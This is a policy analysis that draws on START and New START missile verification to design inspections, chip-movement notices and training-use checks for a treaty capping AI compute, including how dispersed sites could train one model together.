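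Once the state announced that the dispersal was over, its road-mobile launchers had to be inside their deployment areas or on their way to another declared facility. Within three days, it had to resume its notifications and either send a complete update of its treaty data or supply every notice it had missed. The other side could inspect bases and request displays again after four days. It could also request two extra displays within 30 days of the dispersal's end.

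### Why the exemption was worth the risk

Without the exemption, an attacker preparing a first strike could have demanded an inspection to bring a base's launchers back to their garages. Hobson estimated that they were about 24 times cheaper to destroy there than after an hour's drive. A display would have exposed fewer launchers but put them in the open at a predictable time.

The treaty's withdrawal clause required six months' notice, which was too slow for a crisis. Without Article XIV, a government that feared an attack that week would have had to break the treaty or leave its missiles exposed. Most governments would have broken it, and the treaty might not have survived the crisis. Article XIV gave them a legal way to disperse their missiles and a timetable for resuming the checks.

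The exemption had risks. A state could have brought hidden missiles out of storage during a dispersal and mixed them with the legal ones. It could also have claimed an endless crisis to stop the inspections permanently. The checks would have stopped when each government most wanted to know what the other was doing. Satellites might have photographed launchers leaving their bases up to 18 hours before the state sent a message explaining why. Earlier notice would have been less alarming, but it would also have given an attacker time to strike first.

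These risks were probably tolerable for missiles. A state could add hidden launchers to a dispersal only if it had already built them, and the monitors at Votkinsk made it hard to build a secret stock. Keeping launchers in the field is hard on crews and vehicles, which discourages states from claiming a false crisis. If a state had abused the exemption anyway, its treaty partner could have given notice and withdrawn from the treaty.

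The checks after a crisis were the weakest part of the arrangement. Two extra displays could cover at most 20 percent of the road-mobile launchers, and only those at their bases at the time. After a 30-day exercise, inspectors could visit 40 percent of the bases involved, but after a crisis that lasted a year they had only their ordinary quota. A treaty on compute should instead require a more thorough count the longer the suspension lasts.

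### Notices for moving chips

State A would have to report chip movements between declared sites, as START required for relocations. At least 24 hours before a shipment left, it would give the number and model of the chips, the origin and destination, and the date. Within 48 hours of the chips' arrival, it would give their serial numbers. If State A kept its addresses on a sealed list, it could identify the sites by their codes.

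These notices would prevent State A from inventing a shipment to explain missing chips. If inspectors found only 17,000 units at a site that should hold 20,000, State A could not say the other 3,000 had left the day before unless it had already reported the shipment. The serial numbers would prevent chips from being counted twice if State A trucked them ahead of the inspectors.

START's limit of 15 percent would be too high. It would let State A have 150,000 units in transit at once, the number held at seven and a half of its sites, and keep them out of sight for up to 25 days. State A could run them in a hidden data center before delivering them. By the figures in the draft agreement on superintelligence, 16 H100s would need two years to do the amount of computing the draft prohibits in a training run. At the same efficiency, 150,000 of them would need less than two hours.

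Routine movements need a much smaller allowance. If State A replaced all its chips every five years, it would receive 200,000 units and send away 200,000 each year. Even if every delivery took 25 days, only about 27,000 units would be in transit at a time. A limit of 5 percent, or 50,000 units, would be well above that. Ten days is long enough to truck chips across most countries.

Small shipments need a simpler procedure because failed chips constantly need replacing. State A could report shipments of fewer than 500 units in a monthly summary. But if each of the 50 sites sent away 499 units in the same week, 24,950 units would be moving without notice, more than a whole site holds. The treaty would therefore also need to cap the monthly total of small shipments. If 5 percent of State A's chips failed each year, it would need about 4,200 replacements a month, so a cap of 5,000 would be enough.

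Companies would object that the notices reveal their customers and expansion plans. Governments could partly address this by drawing on START's publication rules, keeping the notices confidential for an agreed period and never publishing locations or serial numbers. A three-month period may be too short for a company planning a new product, but State A could be allowed to extend it, as the sender of a START notice could.

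A treaty would also need offices like the risk reduction centers, staffed day and night. Computers could exchange much of the routine messaging, but someone should be available to respond if, for example, 30,000 units fail to arrive on time.

### Work that moves without the chips

Chip notices would not cover the movement of AI models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a state can copy them over a network without moving any chips. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, State A could copy it to another site in less than three minutes. State A could also send the model to rented chips abroad or to an undeclared data center.

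None of this would break a limit on the number of chips, since the number at each site would stay the same. But it would matter a great deal to a treaty that restricted particular models or kinds of work, because inspectors could count every chip correctly and still be wrong about where State A ran its most important model.

Because models are easy to copy, State A can also keep copies of important ones at all 50 sites in peacetime and shift the work to the surviving chips if it loses some sites in an attack. It therefore needs less freedom to move hardware in a crisis than the owner of mobile missiles did.

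### Counting chips at short notice

START's inspection timetable would suit State A's fixed sites with few changes. Inspectors would announce their arrival first and name the site later. Starting one hour after they named it, nothing large enough to hold a server could leave the building until they had searched it. State A would have at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection, but without knowing which site, it would have to remove excess chips from all of them to be safe, and trucks at many data centers on the same night would be conspicuous.

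A team of ten inspectors could do the count in a day. If the site used GB200 racks, they would have about 109 to count. To check 300 serial numbers as well, five pairs of inspectors would each have to examine 60 chips, or two or three an hour.

Suppose State A hides excess chips at five of its 50 declared sites, and inspectors visit ten different sites at random each year. The chance that they miss all five is

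(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) = 0.31.

They therefore have about a 69 percent chance of reaching at least one. Over two years, with a new random choice each year, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The table gives the one-year chance for other numbers of inspections and sites.

| Sites with excess chips | 10 inspections a year | 15 inspections a year | 25 inspections a year |
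|---|---|---|---|
| 1 declared site | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 declared sites | 50% | 67% | 88% |
| 5 declared sites | 69% | 85% | 97% |
| 10 declared sites | 92% | 98% | More than 99% |
| Any number of undeclared sites | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the chances of reaching a site with extra chips, which the inspectors would still have to notice. A cheater would do best to put all the extra chips in one place, since spreading them out would give inspectors more sites where they could find some. But 20,000 extra units at one declared site would roughly double its power use, which outsiders might detect. Inspectors who used such clues would do better than if they chose every site at random. They should still choose some sites at random, so that State A could not learn which signs to avoid.

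Inspecting declared sites, however often, would not reveal an undeclared one. A state that expected frequent inspections would have a reason to put its excess chips in a secret building. START's suspect-site inspections had the same weakness because they covered only listed sites. If one side was concerned about activity elsewhere, it could only raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission.

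The compute treaty should not copy START's limit of two inspections a year at one facility. If inspectors had visited a data center twice by June, State A could keep excess chips there until January without risking another inspection. START's other checks reduced this danger for missiles. For chips, it would be better to let inspectors return to any site at any time, within the yearly total.

Displays would work only for containers. Within 12 hours of a request, State A could line up ten containers outside a depot for satellites to count. Opening the roof of a data center would reveal little about the chips inside. The nearest equivalent for a data center would be to have every registered chip at the site prove its identity remotely on request, though this would have the same weaknesses as on-chip location checks.

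### A crisis clause for State A

The 50 containers, with 100,000 units in all, would need much the same freedom as missile launchers. In a crisis, State A could send them out of their operating areas and stop both reporting their positions and displaying them at depots. As with missiles, it would have to announce the dispersal within 18 hours and give its reasons.

The fixed sites are different because workers could hardly move the chips out in time. Even if they could disconnect and load two racks an hour, emptying a site of 109 racks would take more than two days. An inspection does not gather those chips into one place or make them easier to hit, so the main argument for suspending missile inspections does not apply. State A would still have reason to keep foreign inspectors out, since they might report bomb damage or learn which buildings were still working.

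A compromise would be to suspend visits but leave the seals in place and the cameras running. The cameras would store their recordings in a locked case at the site instead of sending them abroad, and inspectors would collect them after the crisis. If the seals on a row of racks were unbroken, the inspectors would not have to count those racks again. State A might destroy the recordings and blame the attack, but it would have trouble explaining why recordings were missing from sites nobody had bombed.

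Monitoring at chip plants should continue throughout a dispersal. A state could not have added many missiles to its force during a few months of dispersal, but chip factories produce much faster. Nvidia was shipping about 8,000 AI processor packages a day in 2025. If these were all as powerful as the chips in a GB200 rack, 60 days of shipments would equal about 1.2 million reference-chip units, more than State A's entire limit. If State A could receive uncounted chips in a crisis, later inspections could not restore a reliable total.

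The count afterward should also be larger than START's. State A could have three days to report where its containers were and two weeks to send a full list of its chips. It would then display all the containers at their depots, where a 51st would be obvious. Inspectors would visit 20 of the 50 fixed sites, or 40 percent, the share of bases that START allowed to be inspected after an exercise. If five sites had excess chips, the inspectors would have about a 93 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. Two extra visits, to match START's two extra displays, would give them only a 19 percent chance. START let each side conduct up to ten baseline inspections at once, so inspectors could make the 20 visits in two rounds.

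Even a perfect recount would leave one danger that missiles did not pose. A missile hidden for two months comes back unchanged, and its owner has gained nothing permanent. Chips can work while they are hidden, so in two months State A might train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. It would keep that model even if inspectors later confirmed that every chip was back in place.

The clause therefore needs a time limit, which START's did not have. After 60 days, State A would have to readmit inspectors or release its partners from their own limits. State A would probably accept this deadline if the treaty only capped rivals' chips, since it could still protect its containers and keep copies of its models everywhere. If the treaty was meant to stop even a single dangerous training run, 60 days without checks would be too long. The members would have to limit the exemption to a few containers,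 with too few chips to complete such a run before inspectors returned.

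## Checking what dispersed chips are used for

START mainly limited what each side could possess. An SS-25 had one purpose, so once the treaty had capped warheads and launchers, inspectors had little need to check how each missile was used. An AI chip can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a new model, so many proposed AI agreements limit use as well as possession. For example, the draft agreement on superintelligence prohibits training runs above a set amount of computation but lets owners keep the chips for other work.

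The missile treaties are little help in checking what chips are used for, and dispersal makes checking harder because separate sites can train one model together. Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold invented for this example. If State A's chips work at 40 percent of their rated speed, a common rate in training, one site of 20,000 reference-chip units would take about 146 days to reach the threshold. All 50 sites working together would take about three days. An inspector looking at each site separately might see nothing resembling a prohibited run.

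### Warhead inspections and flight-test data

The START inspections that came closest to checking how a state used its missiles counted the reentry vehicles on a single missile. There were ten a year, with no more than two at the same base. According to the Federation of American Scientists, crews at the chosen base could not open closed silo doors or start removing or installing the missiles' front sections. The inspectors then picked a restricted area, saw a diagram of it, and chose a launcher or garage. They could also send up to four people to confirm that a launcher declared empty was empty.

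The owner could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If one missile in ten had carried too many reentry vehicles, ten random inspections would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

Freezing movement at a base for a few hours worked because a missile's load rarely changes. A chip's work can change in seconds, so examining it today doesn't show what it was doing last week. Verifiers would need a record of past work that the owner could not alter afterward.

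START's rules on flight tests did provide such records. Article X required each side to broadcast its missiles' in-flight measurements, called telemetry, and to hand over recordings later. It also banned encryption, with few exceptions. The data helped the other side work out a missile's throw-weight and how many reentry vehicles it had released, which the counting rules depended on.

A compute treaty could require State A to hand over logs of its training runs, much as the Soviet Union handed over recordings of its missile flight tests. American radars and satellites could detect those tests, so Washington knew which recordings to expect. But nothing outside a data center reliably shows that a training run has begun, so State A could leave out a run even if every log it supplied was accurate.

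### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different batches of data and combine their corrections to the model after every step. They need very fast connections, and one slow or failed chip can hold up all the others. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets sites work alone for longer:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
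2. It trains its copy for an agreed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference to a coordinating computer.
4. The coordinator averages the differences, uses the result to update the shared model, and sends the update back.

Exchanging updates every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data the sites send to about one twenty-fourth. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, which trains a model on many consumer devices without collecting their data in one place. The drawback it identifies is that combining separately trained copies produces a poorer update.

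Early versions still made every site wait at each exchange. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google removed the wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their system divides the model into 24 fragments, sends one in the background at each step, and combines whichever copies have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight separate groups achieved 88 percent of the useful work possible without failures, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could carry on without its failed chips.

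The groups could also use different generations of chips and join a run partway through. This is convenient for Google, but it makes verification harder because a site could contribute to a forbidden run for a few hours and then return to its declared work.

### The largest runs and the connections they need

Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the regions were connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The loss of quality appears small. In Google's benchmark tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. But the published comparisons only go up to 9 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

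According to Aigazine's *Decentralized AI Training*, Nvidia showed that it could train its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across data centers 1,000 kilometers apart without a meaningful loss of performance.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet, which are much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists the 40-billion-parameter Consilience among the communities' largest models, and estimates that these models took about 1,000 times less compute to train than leading models. Epoch also found that the compute in such runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, but Epoch says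 this would take "an astounding amount of resources".

A state with its own data centers could train a model across dispersed sites more easily than a group relying on ordinary computers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the view that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, but that several small data centers might manage it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first, but a state that feared attack or wanted to conceal a run might spread its training across sites sooner.

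The connections must carry an update roughly as large as the model. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that a very small model needed 5 bits per weight and could tolerate missing 2 percent of exchanges. A language model with 70 million weights needed only 1 bit per weight early in training. Nobody has measured what a large model needs late in training. At 5 bits per weight, an update for a model with one trillion weights would take about 17 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, or 50 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. Douillard considers 2 to 5 gigabits per second achievable with existing connections between data centers, so State A probably would not have to build a conspicuous new network.

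### Adding up the unexplained hours

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check many sites at once. Each data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and verifiers test whether the register is accurate. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Verifiers have to add up the unexplained hours across all the sites. At 40 percent of rated speed, each of State A's sites can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If 1 percent of that is unexplained at one site, the gap is 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the invented threshold. If 1 percent is unexplained at all 50 sites, the total is 1.25 × 10²⁶, enough for a forbidden run. A single site with a million units would require the same accuracy, but verifiers would have to achieve it in only one place.

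### Limiting and recording network traffic

The least intrusive design restricts the connections between chips without examining the data they carry. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. For example, a limit of 10 megabits per second would allow about 200,000 words of text a second, which is probably enough for 128 chips answering questions. But a training update for a model with 100 billion weights, at 5 bits per weight, would take about 14 hours to send at that speed, compared with 100 seconds at 5 gigabits per second.

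Inspectors would have to examine the cables and make sure nobody added more, but they would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think the design needs only minor changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that training methods keep reducing how much data sites exchange. If 1 bit per weight were enough, the 14 hours would fall to less than three.

The limit would also obstruct lawful training and work with video. State A's plans for surviving an attack might require copying a trillion-weight model to another site in minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, so State A would have to deliver new models on storage drives under supervision.

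Sites that lawfully train models need fast connections, so verifiers would have to record the traffic instead. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so verifiers can compare it with the declared work. Technicians could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Both sides would have to trust the taps, and researchers still have to develop a dependable way to confirm from the traffic that a group of chips did only what its owner declared.

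Tapping every connection would produce too much data, so Harack and colleagues would focus on the traffic entering and leaving each group. Dispersal helps a little because updates between State A's sites have to leave the buildings on cables that inspectors can monitor. In one giant data center, those updates would stay inside.

### Re-running samples of work

Verifiers can also test a record by repeating some of the work:

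1. While the chips run, the owner stores the program, the data and periodic copies of the model. It gives the verifier short codes computed from them, like those on a sealed list of addresses.
2. The verifier later chooses some periods at random.
3. The owner sends the stored material for those periods to a small group of computers that both sides trust. The codes show whether the owner has changed anything.
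4. These computers repeat the work and compare the results.

The codes, like START's rule against opening silo doors, keep the owner from changing the evidence after learning what the inspectors have chosen.

If 0.1 percent of State A's records were false, 3,000 random samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including a false one. 0.1 percent of State A's compute is about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations a year, well below the threshold. If each sample were an hour's work by 128 chips, a trusted group of 128 similar chips could repeat all 3,000 in about four months.

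This calculation assumes that verifiers recognize a false record when they re-run it. According to Baker and colleagues, how to detect programs and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an unsolved problem. An honestly reported computation can also give slightly different results when re-run, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order.

Low-communication training has mixed effects on this method. Updates arrive at unpredictable times, which makes a run harder to repeat, but Douillard and colleagues log the order of events so that they can replay the run exactly. Each site works alone between exchanges, so a verifier with a record of the incoming updates might be able to repeat one site's share of the training without repeating the rest. However, Google designed its logs to help its own engineers, and it would be much harder to use such logs to check a state that is trying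 to deceive inspectors.

### Power and other physical signals

Re-running samples cannot reveal work that the owner never recorded. Power meters could help, since busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. If State A declared half the chips at a site idle overnight, but the site still drew its full 20 megawatts, State A would have to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues would use such readings to estimate how much computing a data center had done, then compare the estimate with the declared total.

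The estimate would have to be very accurate, because an error of 2 percent across State A's sites would equal 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, two and a half times the threshold. Physical signals also do not reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that even detailed power readings from inside a data center cannot yet do this, including when the owner is not trying to mislead. Scher and Thiergart think it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what each kind of work looked like.

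More detailed readings could also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from the model it is running. Totals over longer periods avoid that danger but show less detail, so power meters are better for finding large discrepancies than for identifying a particular training run.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, combine several of these methods. They deliberately assume that training across distant sites will lose little efficiency and that armed forces will use some of the chips for secret work. Under their scheme:

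1. Both sides inspect the hardware in State A's data centers, then use seals, cameras and other sensors to detect tampering.
2. As the chips work, their built-in security features, or special devices on the network, produce codes for the data and programs.
3. State A sends the underlying material, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both sides have helped build and secure.
4. The neutral data center checks the material against the codes and runs the other side's tests on it. Both sides learn the results, but neither sees the other's secrets, and the neutral center then deletes the data.

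The hardware could also encrypt each new model with two keys, one from each side. State A could not use the model until the model had passed the tests and the other side had released its key, which would give State A a reason to cooperate quickly.

The built-in features already exist on some leading chips, though researchers still need to test them against the most capable attackers. Special network devices might take only several months of focused work to develop, but the difficulty and cost of installing them widely are unknown.

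The scheme cannot fully check work that uses the internet or other outside tools, which is a large gap because AI agents now use them routinely. The scheme also complicates repairs, since inspectors might have to watch technicians replace chips. At the 5 percent yearly failure rate assumed earlier, each site would need nearly three replacements a day.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to monitor chips without locating them, which they call highly speculative. Both sides would inspect and seal a container of chips, and State A would then move it to a secret location. The container would send encrypted data showing that nobody had tampered with it and that the chips' work followed the rules. The other side might find the container by causing a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the response of the container's sensors. In a crisis, State A would probably want to cut off the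 data, which would end the checks.

### From one site to 50

If State A moved its million units from one site to 50 smaller ones, some verification costs would stay about the same because they depend on the number of chips or samples. Others would rise with the number of buildings.

| Method | Main assumption | Readiness | Effect of moving from one site to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between groups | Inspectors can find every cable | Minor changes to existing technology | About 7,800 groups of 128 chips either way, but 50 buildings to search |
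| Network taps | Both sides trust the devices | Devices and analysis need development | Similar number of taps, but 50 places to protect them |
| Re-running samples | Trusted computers can repeat the work and recognize false records | Unsolved problems with faked records | 3,000 samples either way for the national total |
| Power readings | Verifiers can estimate computing accurately from power use | Useful for large discrepancies only | 50 sets of sensors to install and protect |
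| Oxford scheme | Both sides trust the inspected hardware and the neutral data center | About five years of serious effort | One neutral data center either way, but 50 sites to inspect and monitor |

Verifiers would need 150,000 samples to have the same confidence about each site separately, but a rule on training runs depends mainly on the national total.

### Whether a limit on possession is enough

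A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by limiting only the number of chips, so that inspectors would just have to count them. State A could not perform more operations than its million chips allow, no matter how it arranged them or trained across sites. A limit on numbers would probably be enough for rivals who only wanted to prevent each other from building a much larger stock.

Because AI chips also have commercial uses, though, a cap on their number is an imprecise way to limit training. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs a month as large as the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4. A cap high enough for ordinary business would therefore allow a great deal of training, while a cap low enough to prevent that training would also shut down useful services. Better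 algorithms would weaken any fixed cap over time by making it possible to train more capable models on the same chips.

Baker and colleagues similarly criticize American export controls for keeping chips from harmless users as well as military ones in more than a dozen countries. If sellers could verify what buyers did with the chips, they might be able to sell more of them without giving up the controls' security aims. But the researchers also point out that proving a training run stayed below a certain size does not prove that the limit addressed the danger.

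Capping chips first, then restricting their use more closely where the checks are manageable, is probably the most practical course. State A could declare five of its sites for training and accept taps, re-runs and resident inspectors there. Those sites would need close attention because together they could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The other 45 sites would run finished models with slow connections.

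This would make verification less burdensome but would also remove some of the protection that dispersal gives. An attacker could stop State A's lawful training by destroying five sites, although the other 45 could keep running the models they already had. If State A wanted its training to survive such an attack, it would have to accept the more intrusive checks at more of its sites.

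## Judging compliance and the danger of hidden stocks

No inspection system finds every violation, so governments have to decide which ones they most need to catch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A violation was militarily significant if it might undermine the other side's security.

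The Reagan administration thought this too lenient, because a government that freely broke small rules could gain politically even without a military gain. It adopted a standard of "effective verification", which also covered lesser violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. In 1988 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, defended the INF Treaty by claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful banned force for long without the United States seeing some sign of it.

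Under either standard, a state has to compare how fast a violation can grow with how fast the state can react. Suppose one state needs three years to build 100 secret missiles, and its rival needs one year to add enough warheads to offset them. The rival then has two years to discover the program and decide what to do. A method that was certain to find the missiles, but only after four years, would fail both standards.

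### Disputes over mobile launchers under START

Both sides met START's main limits. The State Department's 2005 compliance report, reproduced by FAS, put the combined forces of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan at 1,136 launchers and 5,518 warheads in December 2001, below the limits of 1,600 and 6,000. The United States hosted 30 inspections a year in 2002 and 2003. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports the department's later finding that Russia had kept to the main limits for all 15 years.

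Mobile missiles still caused repeated disputes. START required Russia to declare when new road-mobile launchers left their factory, but Russia drove some of them to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without doing so. The 2005 report found that these violations were continuing.

At two bases, Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods while it was building those areas. The two governments agreed on a temporary arrangement that let Americans inspect the launchers where they were. Russia later moved the missiles away and closed the areas. The United States still called the practice a violation but considered the matter settled.

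Russia also stopped inspectors from measuring the canisters of SS-24s on trains, and similar disputes arose over the SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27. Some covers that Russia used during warhead inspections were so large that inspectors could not tell how many reentry vehicles were underneath. Russia let inspectors use radiation detectors to check that some extra objects were not nuclear, which resolved some American concerns.

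START sent such disputes to its joint commission, where the parties had to agree because no judge could rule on them. This could be slow, and some issues from the treaty's first year were still open a decade later. In the dispute over the SS-25's warheads, Russia held a three-day demonstration at a missile base in February 2006, and the United States put it on the commission's record in May 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

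Russia also objected that the United States had converted five ICBM silos in California to hold missile defense interceptors. The commission did not settle the dispute, but New START later banned further conversions of this kind in response.

Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official then responsible for compliance, told reporters in 2010 that the most significant disputes had been resolved and that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. The second claim is wrong, since the United States explicitly accused Russia of violations in its 2005 report. Her claim that Russia had no history of cheating on the treaty's central obligations is better supported. Most of the disputes concerned access to missiles the United States already knew about.

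The Heritage Foundation drew a harsher lesson from the launchers outside their restricted areas. Russia had shown it could operate mobile missiles for long periods from places very unlike their normal bases, so it might be able to run a secret force the same way. The United States noticed these launchers, but it might not have noticed others that Russia was trying to hide.

### Baker's finding and the critics' list

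Baker counts the INF Treaty, START and New START among the strongest nuclear verification systems and finds that these systems had "zero known major failures". They detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. International nuclear inspections before the 1990s were weaker. They concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons while under inspection.

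Critics emphasize how often Moscow broke its promises. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) cites a bipartisan commission's 2023 conclusion that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States over 20 years. The most serious case in Schneider's account of the INF Treaty is a ground-launched cruise missile that American officials said Russia had tested in violation of the treaty. The Obama administration began raising the issue with Moscow in May 2013 and informed its NATO allies in January 2014.

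Schneider also describes a dispute at Votkinsk in December 1993, three years after the one over CargoScan. Russia sent out a canister, said it contained a training model of a new missile, and refused to allow the full range of inspections. The eventual settlement narrowed the American right to make images of a canister's contents.

Baker and Schneider largely measure different things. Baker asks whether monitors detected major violations, while Schneider asks whether Russia complied. The cruise missile counts as a detection success, but Russia kept it, and the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Effective verification requires responding to violations as well as detecting them, and here the response did not restore compliance.

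Baker's finding also covers only known failures, since nobody can count violations that escaped notice. But the State Department's published findings on START were detailed enough to mention oversized warhead covers, and they did not allege a hidden force of mobile ICBMs.

### What New START dropped and kept

By 2010 the United States had been monitoring Russia's missiles for 15 years, and both governments wanted cheaper and simpler rules. The Congressional Research Service and the Heritage Foundation describe the main changes.

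| Subject | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| New mobile missiles | Resident monitors at the factory gate | Notice at least 48 hours before a missile leaves the plant |
| Home bases for road-mobile launchers | Restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometers | No limit on size |
| Routine movements | Deployment areas of at most 125,000 square kilometers | No limit on area |
| Displays for satellites | Seven requests a year | None |
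| Exercise dispersals | Notices, with inspections afterward | Neither |
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | At most 250 | No separate limit |
| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers |
| Missile warheads | A number assigned to each type | The actual number on each missile |
| Inspections under yearly quotas | 28 | 18 |

The drop from 28 inspections to 18 was smaller than it looks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), ten of the 18 each combined two of START's inspections, the count of weapons at a base and the check of warheads on a missile. Counting those ten twice brings the total back to 28. But inspectors made fewer visits, so a state hiding something at a base faced fewer surprise inspections. Each side used all 18 in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation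 Update* (2012).

New START's method of counting warheads was much more accurate than START's. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that START's rules gave the United States more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. However, the new count depended more on declarations and inspections. Under START, a state that secretly added warheads to its missiles would not have changed its official count unless it exceeded the assigned numbers, but under New START any extra warhead made its declaration false.

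### Whether mobile missiles were still countable

The critics' main complaint was that nobody would independently count new mobile missiles. Russia would supply the serial numbers itself and might give two missiles the same one. Suppose it built two missiles numbered 60, sent one to a declared base and hid the other. Inspectors at the base would find the number they expected. Monitors at the factory gate would have noticed a second number 60 leaving, but under New START inspectors would have discovered the duplicate only if they came across both missiles.

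Critics also worried that Russia could bring extra missiles into its bases after an exercise, since it no longer had to announce exercises or admit inspectors afterward. With no declared deployment areas, a secret base would be harder to identify by satellite. The Heritage Foundation warned that "the entire country can now be a missile base". It cited the SS-16 dispute as evidence that satellites alone might not be enough to settle such a question.

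Reloads were a related concern because New START let Russia keep any number of spare missiles for its mobile launchers. But the treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not, so Russia could not lawfully build a separate set of launchers for the extra missiles. To use the spares in a war, it would have had to reload launchers that had already fired and survived.

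American negotiators replied that they could still follow each missile from production to destruction. The Congressional Research Service adds that Russia was building only six or seven missiles a year in 2010, compared with dozens in the 1980s. Any missiles hidden before START would have been old by then and probably poorly maintained.

The reply was reasonable for 2010. At six or seven missiles a year, Russia would have built about 100 over 15 years, and hiding a tenth of them would have given it only ten. But New START had no provision to bring back the monitors automatically if production rose. The negotiators' argument also relied on inspections, which lasted only nine of the treaty's 15 years.

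### How the checks lapsed

The two countries agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notices but said it would keep to the main limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notices in return.

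The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024. However, it says Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department therefore could not certify Russia's compliance, but it did not find that the noncompliance threatened American national security.

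By the older standard of adequate verification, this was a fairly good result. Four years after the last inspection, the United States could still rule out a large violation, but not a small one, because satellite images don't show how many warheads are on a missile. Russia's notices had also helped analysts count warheads. When a submarine went in for long maintenance, for example, Russia would report that the submarine's missiles were no longer deployed, and American analysts could subtract their warheads.

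Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, is much less confident, arguing that Russia could have secretly added warheads to much of its force since March 2020. Schneider also notes that Senator Christopher Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, said in 2010 that the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit even with every inspection in place. According to Schneider, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had likely exceeded the treaty's limits more than once in recent years. If so, the doubt about small violations was justified, but that finding alone does not show that Russia committed a large one.

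New START expired on February 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts that Putin had offered to keep observing the limits if the United States did. President Trump said the two countries should negotiate a better treaty instead of extending the old one. On February 11, Russian officials said they would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, but no inspections or data exchanges support that promise.

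On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

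The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory soon. It suggests that states could instead help each other count launchers and bombers by satellite. Such an agreement would be of little use for counting AI chips, which sit inside buildings.

### What 50,000 hidden units could do

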